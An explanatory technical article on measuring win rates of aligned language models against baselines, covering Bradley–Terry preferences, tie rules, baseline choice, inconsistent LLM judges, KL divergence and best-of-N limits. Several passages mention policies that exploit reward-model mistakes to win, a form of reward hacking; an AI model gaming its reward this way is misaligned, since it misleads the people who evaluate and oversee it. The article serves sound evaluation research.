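# Win-rate evaluation of harmlessness and sentiment-controlled text generation

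## How a win rate against a baseline is computed

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's response to another's. Researchers use it to check whether a change to a model had the intended effect, such as whether harmlessness training made its answers less harmful, or whether tuning it to write cheerful film reviews made its reviews more cheerful. The judge may be a person, but it is often a program, because people are slow and expensive.

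*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared two responses to a user who wanted the home address of an heir to a hotel fortune. One response, from a model that the researchers had trained on human preferences, was a refusal on the grounds that looking up private information about people without their consent is unlawful and irresponsible. The other, from an existing dataset, gave no address but included some background, such as the family's place on a list of rich Americans and its ranch in Colorado. GPT-4 chose the refusal.

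The film-review prompt is only the opening of a review, "I'd never seen a". Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-pos*, the information page for a small model tuned towards positive reviews, shows a continuation from before the tuning, "heavier, woodier example of Victorian archite…", and one from after it, "film of this caliber, and I think…". The second wins fairly clearly on sentiment, but the winner on prose style is less obvious, so the result depends on which quality the judge is asked about.

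A *policy* is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Running the model draws one response from that distribution. The *baseline* is whatever the evaluator holds fixed for comparison, usually the model before the training being tested. The *aligned policy* is the model after that training. The *judge* picks the better of two responses. It can be a person, a classifier, a reward model (explained below) or a language model that receives both responses and a question about them.

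### Scores learned from preferences

Training adjusts a model to increase a number called the *training reward*. For film reviews, an existing sentiment classifier can provide this number. In Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, the model is given the start of a real IMDb film review, writes a continuation, and receives the classifier's output as its reward. Harm is harder to detect, so researchers usually train a *reward model* for it, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score.

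The training data are pairs. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, for instance, used about 42,000 examples from a harmlessness dataset of the AI company Anthropic, each with one conversation, two candidate responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. The labels record choices and no scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

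P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, z)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, in which case training moves the two scores towards the right order.

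The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant, such as 10, to every score for a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better, which is a good reason to compare responses to the same prompt.

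The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that score gaps add up, an assumption that counting human verdicts doesn't require. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give this example in *Preference learning made easy* and point out that real preferences need not follow this pattern.

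Reward models can also serve as judges. The one used to train the policy is a poor choice, because responses that exploit its mistakes during training will still win at evaluation. Balashankar and colleagues judge with a larger reward model than the one they train against. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train with a small reward model and judge with a much larger language model given a written prompt.

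### The average over prompts and responses

For one prompt x, one aligned response y and one baseline response z, let w be 1 if the judge prefers y, 0 if it prefers z, and ½ if it finds no difference. Then

win rate = the average of w(x, y, z) over prompts x, aligned responses y to x, and baseline responses z to x

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines the win rate as the probability that the target model's response wins against its opponent's. Balashankar and colleagues use the same idea to define the win rate for a single prompt, and the overall win rate is the average over prompts.

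The win rate averages over responses because a policy often gives different answers to the same prompt. Suppose that for some prompt the aligned policy has two equally likely responses, which the judge scores at 2 and 0.5, and the baseline has two equally likely responses, scored at 1 and 0. The response scored at 2 beats both baseline responses, and the response scored at 0.5 beats only the one at 0, so the aligned policy wins three of the four possible pairings, a win rate of 75% on this prompt. An evaluator who draws one response from each model sees only a win or a loss, and needs many prompts for this random variation to average out. Balashankar and colleagues use win rates on individual prompts as a training signal, so they draw 100 baseline responses for each prompt.

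A judge that compares scores, as in that example, counts every gap, however small, as a full win. Zhang and Ranganath instead average the probability of preference, so a score gap of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model adds 0.73 to the sum. If the verdicts come from people who choose the higher-scoring text with that probability, their wins and losses also average 0.73.

For example, the aligned model and the baseline each respond once to each of four prompts. The judge prefers the aligned model's response on two prompts, prefers the baseline's on one, and calls the last a tie. A tie counts as half a win, so the aligned model's win rate is (1 + 1 + 0 + ½) / 4 = 62.5%.

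The half point for a tie is a convention. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) calls it the simplest treatment and notes that Elo chess ratings use it too. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists two others, a full win to both sides and dropping the tie altogether, and some researchers give the tie to neither side. On the same four verdicts these rules give four different numbers:

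| Rule for ties | Count | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win to each side | 2.5 of 4 | 62.5% |
| A win to neither side | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Drop the tie | 2 of 3 | 66.7% |
| A full win to both sides | 3 of 5 wins awarded | 60% |

Mudgal and colleagues define their win rate with a strict inequality, so a tie counts as 0. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a comparison of AI research agents, does the same, but the rule has little effect there because ties are rare. After rounding to three decimals, only 4 of 168 pairs of agents tie on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on another. Reward models also seldom give two different responses exactly the same score. The rule matters when the scale is coarse. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) have judges choose among five verdicts, from clear loss to clear win, and then score losses as 0,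 ties as ½ and wins as 1. On such a scale, two polite refusals of the same request could easily be judged a tie.

Ties also complicate fitting, because the plain Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two extensions from around 1970, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, that add a parameter for how often ties occur. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons ended in ties.

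With half points for ties, a win rate of 50% means that the judge favors neither policy on average. A policy compared with itself must average 50%, because swapping the two responses turns every win into a loss without changing how the responses are generated. This assumes that the order in which the judge sees the responses doesn't matter, or that the evaluator shuffles it, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Under the strict rule, which counts only outright wins, a policy that ties with itself on 40% of prompts scores 30% against itself, and a reader who takes 50% as the neutral point will think it worse than it is.

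A policy that beats the baseline on every prompt about weapons and loses on every prompt about medicine has a 50% win rate if the prompts are split evenly between the two topics. A 50% win rate therefore does not show that the policy behaves like the baseline.

### What the evaluator has to fix

Every such evaluation fixes six things: the prompts, the baseline, the temperature at which the models generate text, the judge, the criterion put to the judge, and the treatment of ties. Here are five of them, temperature aside, in three evaluations that all draw on Anthropic's dialogue data:

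| Choice | Rafailov and colleagues | Balashankar and colleagues | Mudgal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Single-turn test dialogues | Test dialogues on harmlessness | Held-out Reddit conversations |
| Baseline | Responses that people preferred | Samples from the model before alignment | Samples from the base model |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Larger reward model | Larger language model with a written prompt |
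| Criterion | Which is more helpful | Harmlessness, as learned from preference labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness together |
| Ties | Judge must pick one | Half a win | No win |

A 60% in one column is simply not comparable with a 60% in another.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0 it always chooses the most likely next word, and at higher settings it chooses less likely words more often. In a separate experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had models summarise Reddit posts and compared the summaries with human-written ones. At temperature 0, their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), won about 61% of the time, and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, won about 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. The size of DPO's measured lead therefore depends on the temperature used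 in the test.

The wording of the question can decide which method comes out ahead. In a direct comparison of DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 favoured DPO 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points. For the same summaries, this rose to 54% when the question also asked for concision. Human judges favoured DPO 58% of the time. The same caution applies to the hotel heir example, where GPT-4 chose the refusal when asked about helpfulness and was not asked about harm.

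Changing the prompts can also change the win rate substantially. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate was 61% on Reddit posts and 36% on news articles. The reference summaries also differed, so the prompts alone may not explain the drop.

### What changes with the baseline

The choice of baseline can affect a win-rate ranking at least as much as the choice of judge, though researchers tend to take more care over the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on a benchmark of 750 prompts, with five different judges, and checked how well the resulting rankings agreed with a human one. Their measure of agreement runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Agreement was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst baseline than with the best, depending on the judge. When every model was compared against every other, agreement was 0.18 lower with the worst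 judge than with the best. These results concern ranking many models, not testing one method. For a new method that has an obvious point of comparison, they advise using it as the baseline and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. In harmlessness or sentiment training, that is usually the model before the training.

The same policy can have different win rates against different baselines. Suppose that on a typical prompt the model before training gives a response that scores 0, the aligned policy gives one that scores 1, and the dataset's reference response, which people preferred, scores 1.5. If the judge chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the aligned policy wins 73% of the time against the earlier model and 38% of the time against the reference. Together, these results suggest that training improved the responses but that they still fall short of the ones people picked.

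The neutral point also depends on the baseline. The model before training scores 50% against its own samples, by symmetry, but it could score anything against the references. Readers need that second score to tell whether 38% against the references is progress. In this example the earlier model would win 18% of the time, so 38% is a large gain, though a reader who saw only the 38% would probably take it for a failure.

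A "preferred" response can also be poor. In Anthropic's dataset, a language model wrote two responses and a person chose one as the reference. If both were poor, the reference is only the less poor of the two. The response with the ranch in Colorado was one of these references.

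## What a win rate records and what it leaves out

Preference data record which of two responses someone chose, but not how much better it was. Zhang and Ranganath argue that a win rate, with some freedom in its scale, is the only sound way to score a model from such data alone. Their proof relies on two conditions that are reasonable in general, but either can fail in harmlessness work.

### Why preference data lead to a win rate

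*Preference-consistency* covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and the baseline each have one fixed response to it. The model's score must depend only on the probability that the judge prefers the model's response to the baseline's, and must rise with that probability. The score doesn't have to equal the probability, so the logarithm of the probability would also work.

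*Prevalence-consistency* requires everything to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model answers like model P 70% of the time and like model Q 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times P's score plus 0.3 times Q's. The same rule applies to mixtures of two prompt sets or two baselines.

These conditions settle the form of the score. Any prompt set is a mixture of single prompts, and any model or baseline is a mixture of single responses. Prevalence-consistency breaks the score into these single cases, and preference-consistency gives the score of each one. Adding them up in proportion gives

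score = the average of h(p(x, y, z)) over prompts x, aligned responses y to x, and baseline responses z to x

Here p(x, y, z) is the probability that the judge prefers y to z, and h is any strictly increasing function. When h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

The result rules out some plausible measures. One is the share of prompts on which a method wins more than half of its comparisons, because a method that wins 51% of the time on every prompt would score 100%. Another is ranking accuracy, the share of stored response pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher score or probability than the other. A model can order the stored pairs correctly but almost never generate any of those responses. Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier experiments in which ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

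Preference-consistency is doubtful when some harms are much worse than others. A rude joke and working instructions for making a poison might each lose to a polite refusal 99% of the time, and the condition then requires the evaluator to give them the same score. That is reasonable if the evaluator has only the win rates, which are the same for both. But evaluators can also ask raters how severe each harm is, and the proof no longer applies once they use the answers.

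Under the theorem, the evaluator also chooses the prompts, the baseline and h. "Only a win rate" therefore covers many possible scores, and two of them can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

### Average reward is a different measure

Many evaluators simply average the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model this average belongs to the family too, because the log-odds of a preference equal the score gap:

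ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(x, y) − r(x, z)

If h is the log-odds function, the score is the aligned policy's average reward minus the baseline's. The baseline's average is the same for every method, so ranking methods by average reward gives the same order as ranking them by this version of the win rate.

The equivalence assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and real preferences may not. When they don't, no set of scores reproduces all of them. The reward model can then only approximate them, and its average score no longer corresponds to any win rate under the real preferences.

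Average reward and the ordinary win rate can disagree even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose the baseline always scores 0, policy P always scores 1, and policy Q scores 4 half the time and −1 the other half. Q has the higher average reward, 1.5 against 1, but P has the higher win rate, 73% against about 63%. Q wins 98% of its comparisons when it scores 4 and 27% when it scores −1. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry, a policy that always gives a highest-reward response is best for every version of the win rate and every baseline. Real policies fall short of that, so the choice of h still matters.

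Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, raise a more basic objection to average reward. If people have only ever supplied comparisons, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order those comparisons imply. They study methods that draw several responses and return the one a reward model scores highest, and they judge them by win rate.

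The two measures coincide when quality is binary, because every win is then the same size. If each response is either harmful or harmless, and two responses of the same kind tie, the win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two models' shares of harmless responses. For example, a policy that is harmless 95% of the time has a win rate of 57.5% against a baseline that is harmless 80% of the time.

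### A narrow win counts as much as a wide one

Suppose the aligned policy's response scores 0.1 higher than the baseline's on 90 of 100 prompts and 5 lower on the other 10. The win rate is 90%. In a harmlessness test, this could mean 90 slightly more courteous refusals and 10 sets of dangerous instructions that the baseline did not give. A method with 90 large improvements and 10 trivial losses would also have a 90% win rate.

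The table compares three ways to summarise these results, and adds a second case in which the 10 losses are ten times as large.

| Summary | 10 losses by 5 | 10 losses by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wins | 90% | 90% |
| Average Bradley–Terry probability of preference | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Average score gap | −0.41 | −4.91 |

Averaging win probabilities helps, since a lead of 0.1 now counts as a 52.5% chance of winning and the policy falls below 50% overall. But a probability can't go below zero, so a loss by 50 looks almost the same as a loss by 5. Only the average score gap reflects the difference, and it depends on the scores being accurate. A reward model trained on comparisons may have little basis for scoring one response 50 lower and another only 5 lower.

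If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, every probability is 0 or 1, ties aside. Then h takes only two values, so choosing a different h doesn't change how the methods rank.

A win rate discards some of the information a judge provides. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have the judge choose among five verdicts, which distinguish a slight win from a clear one, but the win rate counts both the same. In a simulation, they compared a test that counts only wins and losses with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference. To detect a small advantage of one model over another, the win-loss test needed about 1,143 prompts and the Wilcoxon test about 930. However, five verdicts still put a very bad loss and a catastrophic one in the same class, so someone should read the losing outputs when evaluating harmlessness.

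### Win rate as a rank among baseline responses

Balashankar and colleagues express the win rate in terms of what they call the *calibrated reward*. A response's calibrated reward is the share of the baseline's responses to the same prompt that score below it, with ties counted as half. A response that outscores 80 of 100 baseline samples and ties with none has an estimated calibrated reward of 0.8. The policy's win rate on a prompt is the average calibrated reward of its responses to that prompt.

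The win rate depends only on the order of the scores for each prompt, so any rescaling that preserves this order leaves it unchanged, even if the rescaling differs from prompt to prompt. But rescaling can change which policy has the higher average reward. Suppose one policy always scores 3 and another scores 1 or 4 with equal chance. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Cubing all the scores gives the second the higher average, 32.5 against 27, although the judge would still prefer the same response in every pair.

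That is an advantage because reward models don't use a consistent scale. Balashankar and colleagues used a helpfulness reward model to score 100 baseline responses to each of 10 test prompts. The relation between score and rank varied by prompt, so the same score gap could separate many baseline responses on one prompt and few on another.

Calibrated reward also cannot exceed 1, so once a response beats everything the baseline produces, improving it further doesn't raise its score. The estimate is fairly coarse. According to an error bound that Balashankar and colleagues use, 100 baseline samples are enough to estimate the scores of all possible responses to a prompt to within about 0.14 of their true values, with 95% probability. Averaging over many prompts reduces the sampling error in an overall win rate, but a claim about a single prompt needs more samples.

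An average rank can also hide a rare bad response, which matters if an attacker can keep asking. Balashankar and colleagues therefore also use a *worst-of-N* comparison, which draws N responses from each model and compares the lowest-scoring ones. Suppose every response from policy P has a calibrated reward of 0.8, while 85% of policy Q's responses beat every baseline response and the other 15% lose to every one. Q has the higher ordinary win rate, 85% to 80%. With N = 4, P loses only if all four baseline responses score above it, which happens 0.16% of the time, so P wins 99.8% of the time. Q wins only if all four of its responses are good, which happens about 52% of the time.

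Prevalence-consistency fails here because the attacker doesn't use responses in proportion to how often the model produces them. An evaluator can restore it by treating "draw four and keep the worst" as the model under test. Training can also account for this attacker. Balashankar and colleagues trained such a policy on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and its worst-of-N win rate was up to 5% higher than that of the best existing method they tested.

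### Rankings that go round in a circle

Because the win rate ignores margins, the ranking of two policies can depend on the baseline even when a single judge scores every response. Suppose policies A, B and C each produce one of three responses with equal probability. The judge scores A's responses at 2, 4 and 9, B's at 1, 6 and 8, and C's at 3, 5 and 7.

A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's responses, so A wins 5 of the 9 pairings. By the same count, B wins 5 of 9 against C, and C wins 5 of 9 against A.

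| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| B | 44.4% | 50% | 55.6% |
| C | 55.6% | 44.4% | 50% |

A beats B directly, but an evaluator who uses C as the baseline will report 55.6% for B and 44.4% for A, which makes B look like the better policy. The judge is consistent, since it always ranks the nine responses in the same order, from 1 to 9. All three policies have an average score of 5, so they would tie on average reward.

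Win rates can also form a cycle when each policy gives only one response per prompt. With three prompts, the judge might rank the policies' responses A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts.

A baseline can also be too weak or too strong to separate two methods. If two methods each win 95% of the time against an untrained model, they both win on at least 90% of the prompts, and those prompts give no evidence about which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same problem with a strong baseline. The strongest model in their set, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on roughly 500 of 750 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, two models received different verdicts only 45% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the most informative baseline, the smaller o3 Mini. Middling models generally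 made better baselines than very strong or very weak ones.

### Inconsistent preferences in language-model judges

A language model that compares two responses at a time can prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible for a judge that assigns each response a score. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers took existing responses from 20 models to the prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and used GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probability of choosing each response. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

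GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when it compared three models of clearly different strength, and on 8.5% when the three models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, whichever models it compared.

These rates include more than full circles. Xu and colleagues also count a prompt as inconsistent if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Two small differences could easily add up to one that exceeds the threshold, so this pattern needn't mean that the judge's preferences are inconsistent. Without the tie band, the rates fall to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so full circles on single prompts were rare.

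When the researchers averaged both orders, no three models formed a circle in the overall win rates. A milder inconsistency remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competing models, won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should then also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. When the researchers instead used one randomly ordered judgment per pair, a circle of three models appeared.

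The choice of baseline affected the rankings when Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of models kept the same position throughout, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a model that drops from fifth to tenth changes six positions even though the other models stay in the same order relative to one another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted pairs of models instead. With one of their judges, the ranking from a single baseline put between 5 and 21 of the 231 pairs in a different order from the ranking based on all pairs, depending on the baseline. Most pairs kept their order, but the choice of baseline may still change which of two closely matched methods ranks higher.

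Asking the judge to reason before answering doesn't solve the problem. For the three similar models, written reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to the order of the responses, but the number of prompts with inconsistent judgments rose from 68 to 153 out of about 800. A checklist of criteria without written reasoning lowered the number only slightly, to 64. Showing each pair in both orders helped more, reducing GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency by 17% to 44% compared with a random order.

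### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into one strength score per model. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% with a fixed baseline to 86.3% with the round-robin. Both the fixed-baseline and round-robin rankings included a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

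For 20 models, that means 13 of 190 pairs are in the wrong order instead of 17. The length correction made a much larger difference, cutting misordered pairs in the fixed-baseline ranking from 35 to 17, so an evaluator with limited time should probably correct for length first.

A full round-robin of 20 models also takes 190 pairings, while comparing one baseline model with the rest takes 19. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of pairings with a scheme modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments. It pairs a new model first with a random opponent, then with the models closest to its current estimated strength. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 takes about 5 pairings instead of 20, and the final rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

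Neither scheme can identify a best policy when there isn't one. In the example with policies A, B and C, each averages 50% over its two opponents, so a round-robin ends in a three-way tie. That is a fair summary, but it depends on which policies take part, just as the earlier results depended on the choice of baseline. If a fourth policy that behaves exactly like C joins, B's average rises to 51.9% and A's falls to 48.1%, although neither policy has changed.

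Someone comparing two harmlessness methods can avoid most of this by testing them against each other as well as against the model before training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparisons for sets of up to three models. With three methods, comparing every pair takes three sets of comparisons, the same number as testing each method against a separate baseline.

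## Comparing methods at the same distance from the baseline

Even a direct comparison of two methods may not show which is better, because one may have moved its model further from the baseline. Most training methods have a setting that controls this distance, and up to a point, models further from the baseline win more often.

*Best-of-N* has the same property and needs no training. It draws N responses from the baseline and returns the one with the highest reward. If the judge uses that same reward and there are no ties, increasing N from 4 to 32 raises the win rate against a single baseline response from 80% to 97%.

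*Rewind-and-repeat* keeps drawing responses until one reaches a set score. Suppose 30% of the baseline's responses reach it. The returned response then beats the other 70% and wins half the time against the top 30%, for a win rate of 85%. This policy is about as far from the baseline as best-of-8, which wins 88.9% of the time. Best-of-4 has a lower win rate than rewind-and-repeat, but it is also closer to the baseline.

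Researchers plot win rate against KL divergence, which measures distance from the baseline, and compare methods at the same KL. The judge tests only one quality, so an aligned policy could achieve a high win rate while losing other abilities the baseline has, such as writing fluently and answering factual questions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a small KL as a sign that the aligned policy has largely kept these abilities.

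### How to measure KL

For a prompt x, write π(y) for the probability that the aligned policy gives response y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the baseline gives it. Then

KL = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from the aligned policy

Evaluators average the KL over prompts. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same.

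Suppose the baseline gives each of two responses half the time, and the aligned policy gives the first 90% of the time. The KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51 nats, so the direction matters. Win-rate plots use the first direction, with responses drawn from the aligned policy.

A language model has too many possible responses to compute the KL exactly, so evaluators estimate it from samples. They draw many responses from the aligned policy, compute each one's probability under both models, and average the logarithms of the ratios. A single response can give a negative value, as the second response does in the example (ln 0.2 = −1.61), and a small sample can give a negative estimate, though the KL itself is never negative.

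Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested several estimators on a small model tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 review openings. With one response per opening, the plain estimator gave 6.76 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A popular alternative, which Schulman proposed in 2020, adds a correction that keeps every term from going negative. It gave 6.28 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The correction becomes very large when the aligned policy writes a negative review that the baseline would have been much more likely to write. Amini and colleagues' own estimator averages over every possible next word at each point in the response, whereas the plain one uses only the word the model chose. This cut the standard deviation to 0.11.

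To draw a curve, researchers need policies at several distances. Reinforcement learning for alignment usually maximises

average reward − β × KL

where β, the regularisation strength, sets the price of moving away from the baseline. A lower β lets the policy move further. Each value of β gives one trained model and one point on the plot. Balashankar and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.09, and Amini and colleagues trained 18 models per method with values from 0.01 to 0.1. For best-of-N, the evaluator varies N instead. One method dominates another, as Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use the term, when its curve is higher at every KL.

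### The best-of-N formulas

Best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1) against the baseline, provided that the judge ranks responses exactly as the selecting reward does and there are no ties. Each comparison uses N + 1 responses drawn from the baseline, N for best-of-N to choose from and one as the opponent. All N + 1 come from the same model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. Best-of-N loses only if the opponent's response scores highest, which has probability 1/(N + 1).

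The KL takes a little more work. Replace each response by its calibrated reward u, its rank among the baseline's responses on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N such ranks has density N·u^(N−1), so best-of-N makes a response of rank u more likely by that factor. Its KL is the average of the factor's logarithm:

KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u)

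Under best-of-N, the average of ln u is −1/N, which gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Following the ranks is enough because best-of-N changes nothing else about the responses. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves a similar result for policies that weight each baseline response by an exponential of its reward. The KL between such a policy and the baseline also equals the KL between their reward distributions.

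### The highest win rate at a given KL

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out how high the win rate can go at each KL. The win rate is the average rank of the aligned policy's responses, so the task is to raise the average rank as much as the KL allows. The best way is to multiply the probability of each baseline response by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c moves the policy further. This gives

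win rate = ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1))

KL = ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (e^c − 1) − ln((e^c − 1)/c)

For example, c = 4.92 gives a KL of 0.64 nats and a win rate of 80.4%. The last column below gives the optimal win rate at the KL of each best-of-N policy.

| N | KL in nats | Best-of-N win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
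| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Best-of-N's win rate is never more than a percentage point below the optimum, and best-of-4's is less than half a point below. Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that stays within a KL limit and almost matches the optimal policy's average reward must be close to that policy. With rank as the reward, their bound implies that best-of-4 is within about 0.02 nats of the optimal policy.

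The drawback of best-of-N is that every answer takes N draws. Rewind-and-repeat takes fewer draws to move the same distance from the baseline. With a 30% pass rate it needs 3.3 draws on average, while best-of-8 needs eight to move that distance. Gui and colleagues train a model, BoNBoN, to imitate best-of-N with one draw per answer.

### What a large lead at equal KL can mean

Suppose that, with the training reward as judge, a new method wins 80% of the time at 0.64 nats from the baseline and an established one wins 72%. The new method cannot be much better than best-of-4, which is already close to the highest win rate possible at that distance. The new method leads by eight points because the established method falls well below that limit. A fair report would plot best-of-4 alongside both methods.

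Standard reinforcement learning can fall short on win rate even if training works perfectly, because it maximises average reward instead. Suppose the baseline's scores on each prompt follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that most responses score low and a few score very high. At a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, the policy with the highest possible average reward averages 2.59, compared with 2.08 for best-of-4. Yet it wins only 72% of the time, because it uses its KL divergence to make a few very high scores more likely, and these count no more than narrow wins. Training on ranks, as Balashankar and colleagues do, removes this mismatch.

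A large lead can also come from using a judge other than the training reward. The optimum in the table is a ceiling for any judge that scores responses one at a time, but best-of-N gets close to it only when the judge is the reward that selects its responses. If a judge's scores were unrelated to the training reward, every method's win rate would stay at 50% however far it moved from the baseline. Real judges fall between these two cases, so methods that handle the reward model's mistakes differently can differ by several points.

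Sriraman and Block study this case and again favour best-of-N. If the reward model and the true preferences seldom differ on pairs of baseline responses, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves as high a win rate as any method can guarantee. If N is too large, best-of-N starts to pick responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model. Their modified version penalises responses that are too unlikely under the baseline, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

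A result above the ceiling, such as 85% at 0.64 nats, suggests a problem with the measurement. The KL estimate may be too low, the sample may be small, or the tie rule may favour the new method. The ceiling applies only if the opponent is the same model from which the evaluator measures the KL, so it does not limit win rates against a dataset's reference responses.

Errors in the KL estimate can also make one method look better than an equally good one. Near 0.64 nats, the optimal curve rises by about two percentage points for each 0.1 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats in one method's estimate can make the two appear about two points apart. Near 2.5 nats, the same error produces a gap of only 0.3 points, but most win rates there are so high that methods have little room to differ.

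### When responses repeat or tie

Beirami and colleagues prove that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers have used as the exact KL of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. They also prove that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Their simplest example is a baseline with two equally likely responses, a good one that scores 1 and a bad one that scores 0.

Best-of-N returns the bad response only if all N draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. The good response beats the bad one and ties with itself, so its win rate against the baseline is 75%, and the bad response's is 25%. Best-of-N's win rate is therefore 75% minus half of 1/2^N.

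| N | Win rate by formula | Actual win rate | KL by formula | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 71.9% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 74.8% | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 75.0% | 2.50 | 0.69 |

However large N becomes, the win rate cannot exceed 75% and the KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because increasing N has no further effect once the policy always gives the good response.

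The formulas are accurate when the baseline rarely repeats itself. If every response has a different score and none has a probability above 1 in 10,000, Beirami and colleagues' bounds put the best-of-8 error below about 0.01 nats for KL and 0.04 percentage points for win rate. But for prompts with one obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France, they found that the KL formula was quite inaccurate even at N of about 20.

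Harmlessness tests can resemble the two-response case. If a judge labels each response only harmful or harmless, thousands of refusals all tie. With a baseline that is harmless 80% of the time, best-of-N can't win more than 60% of the time, and its KL divergence from the baseline can't exceed 0.22 nats. Anyone who expected best-of-32 to win 97% of the time would wrongly conclude that something had failed.

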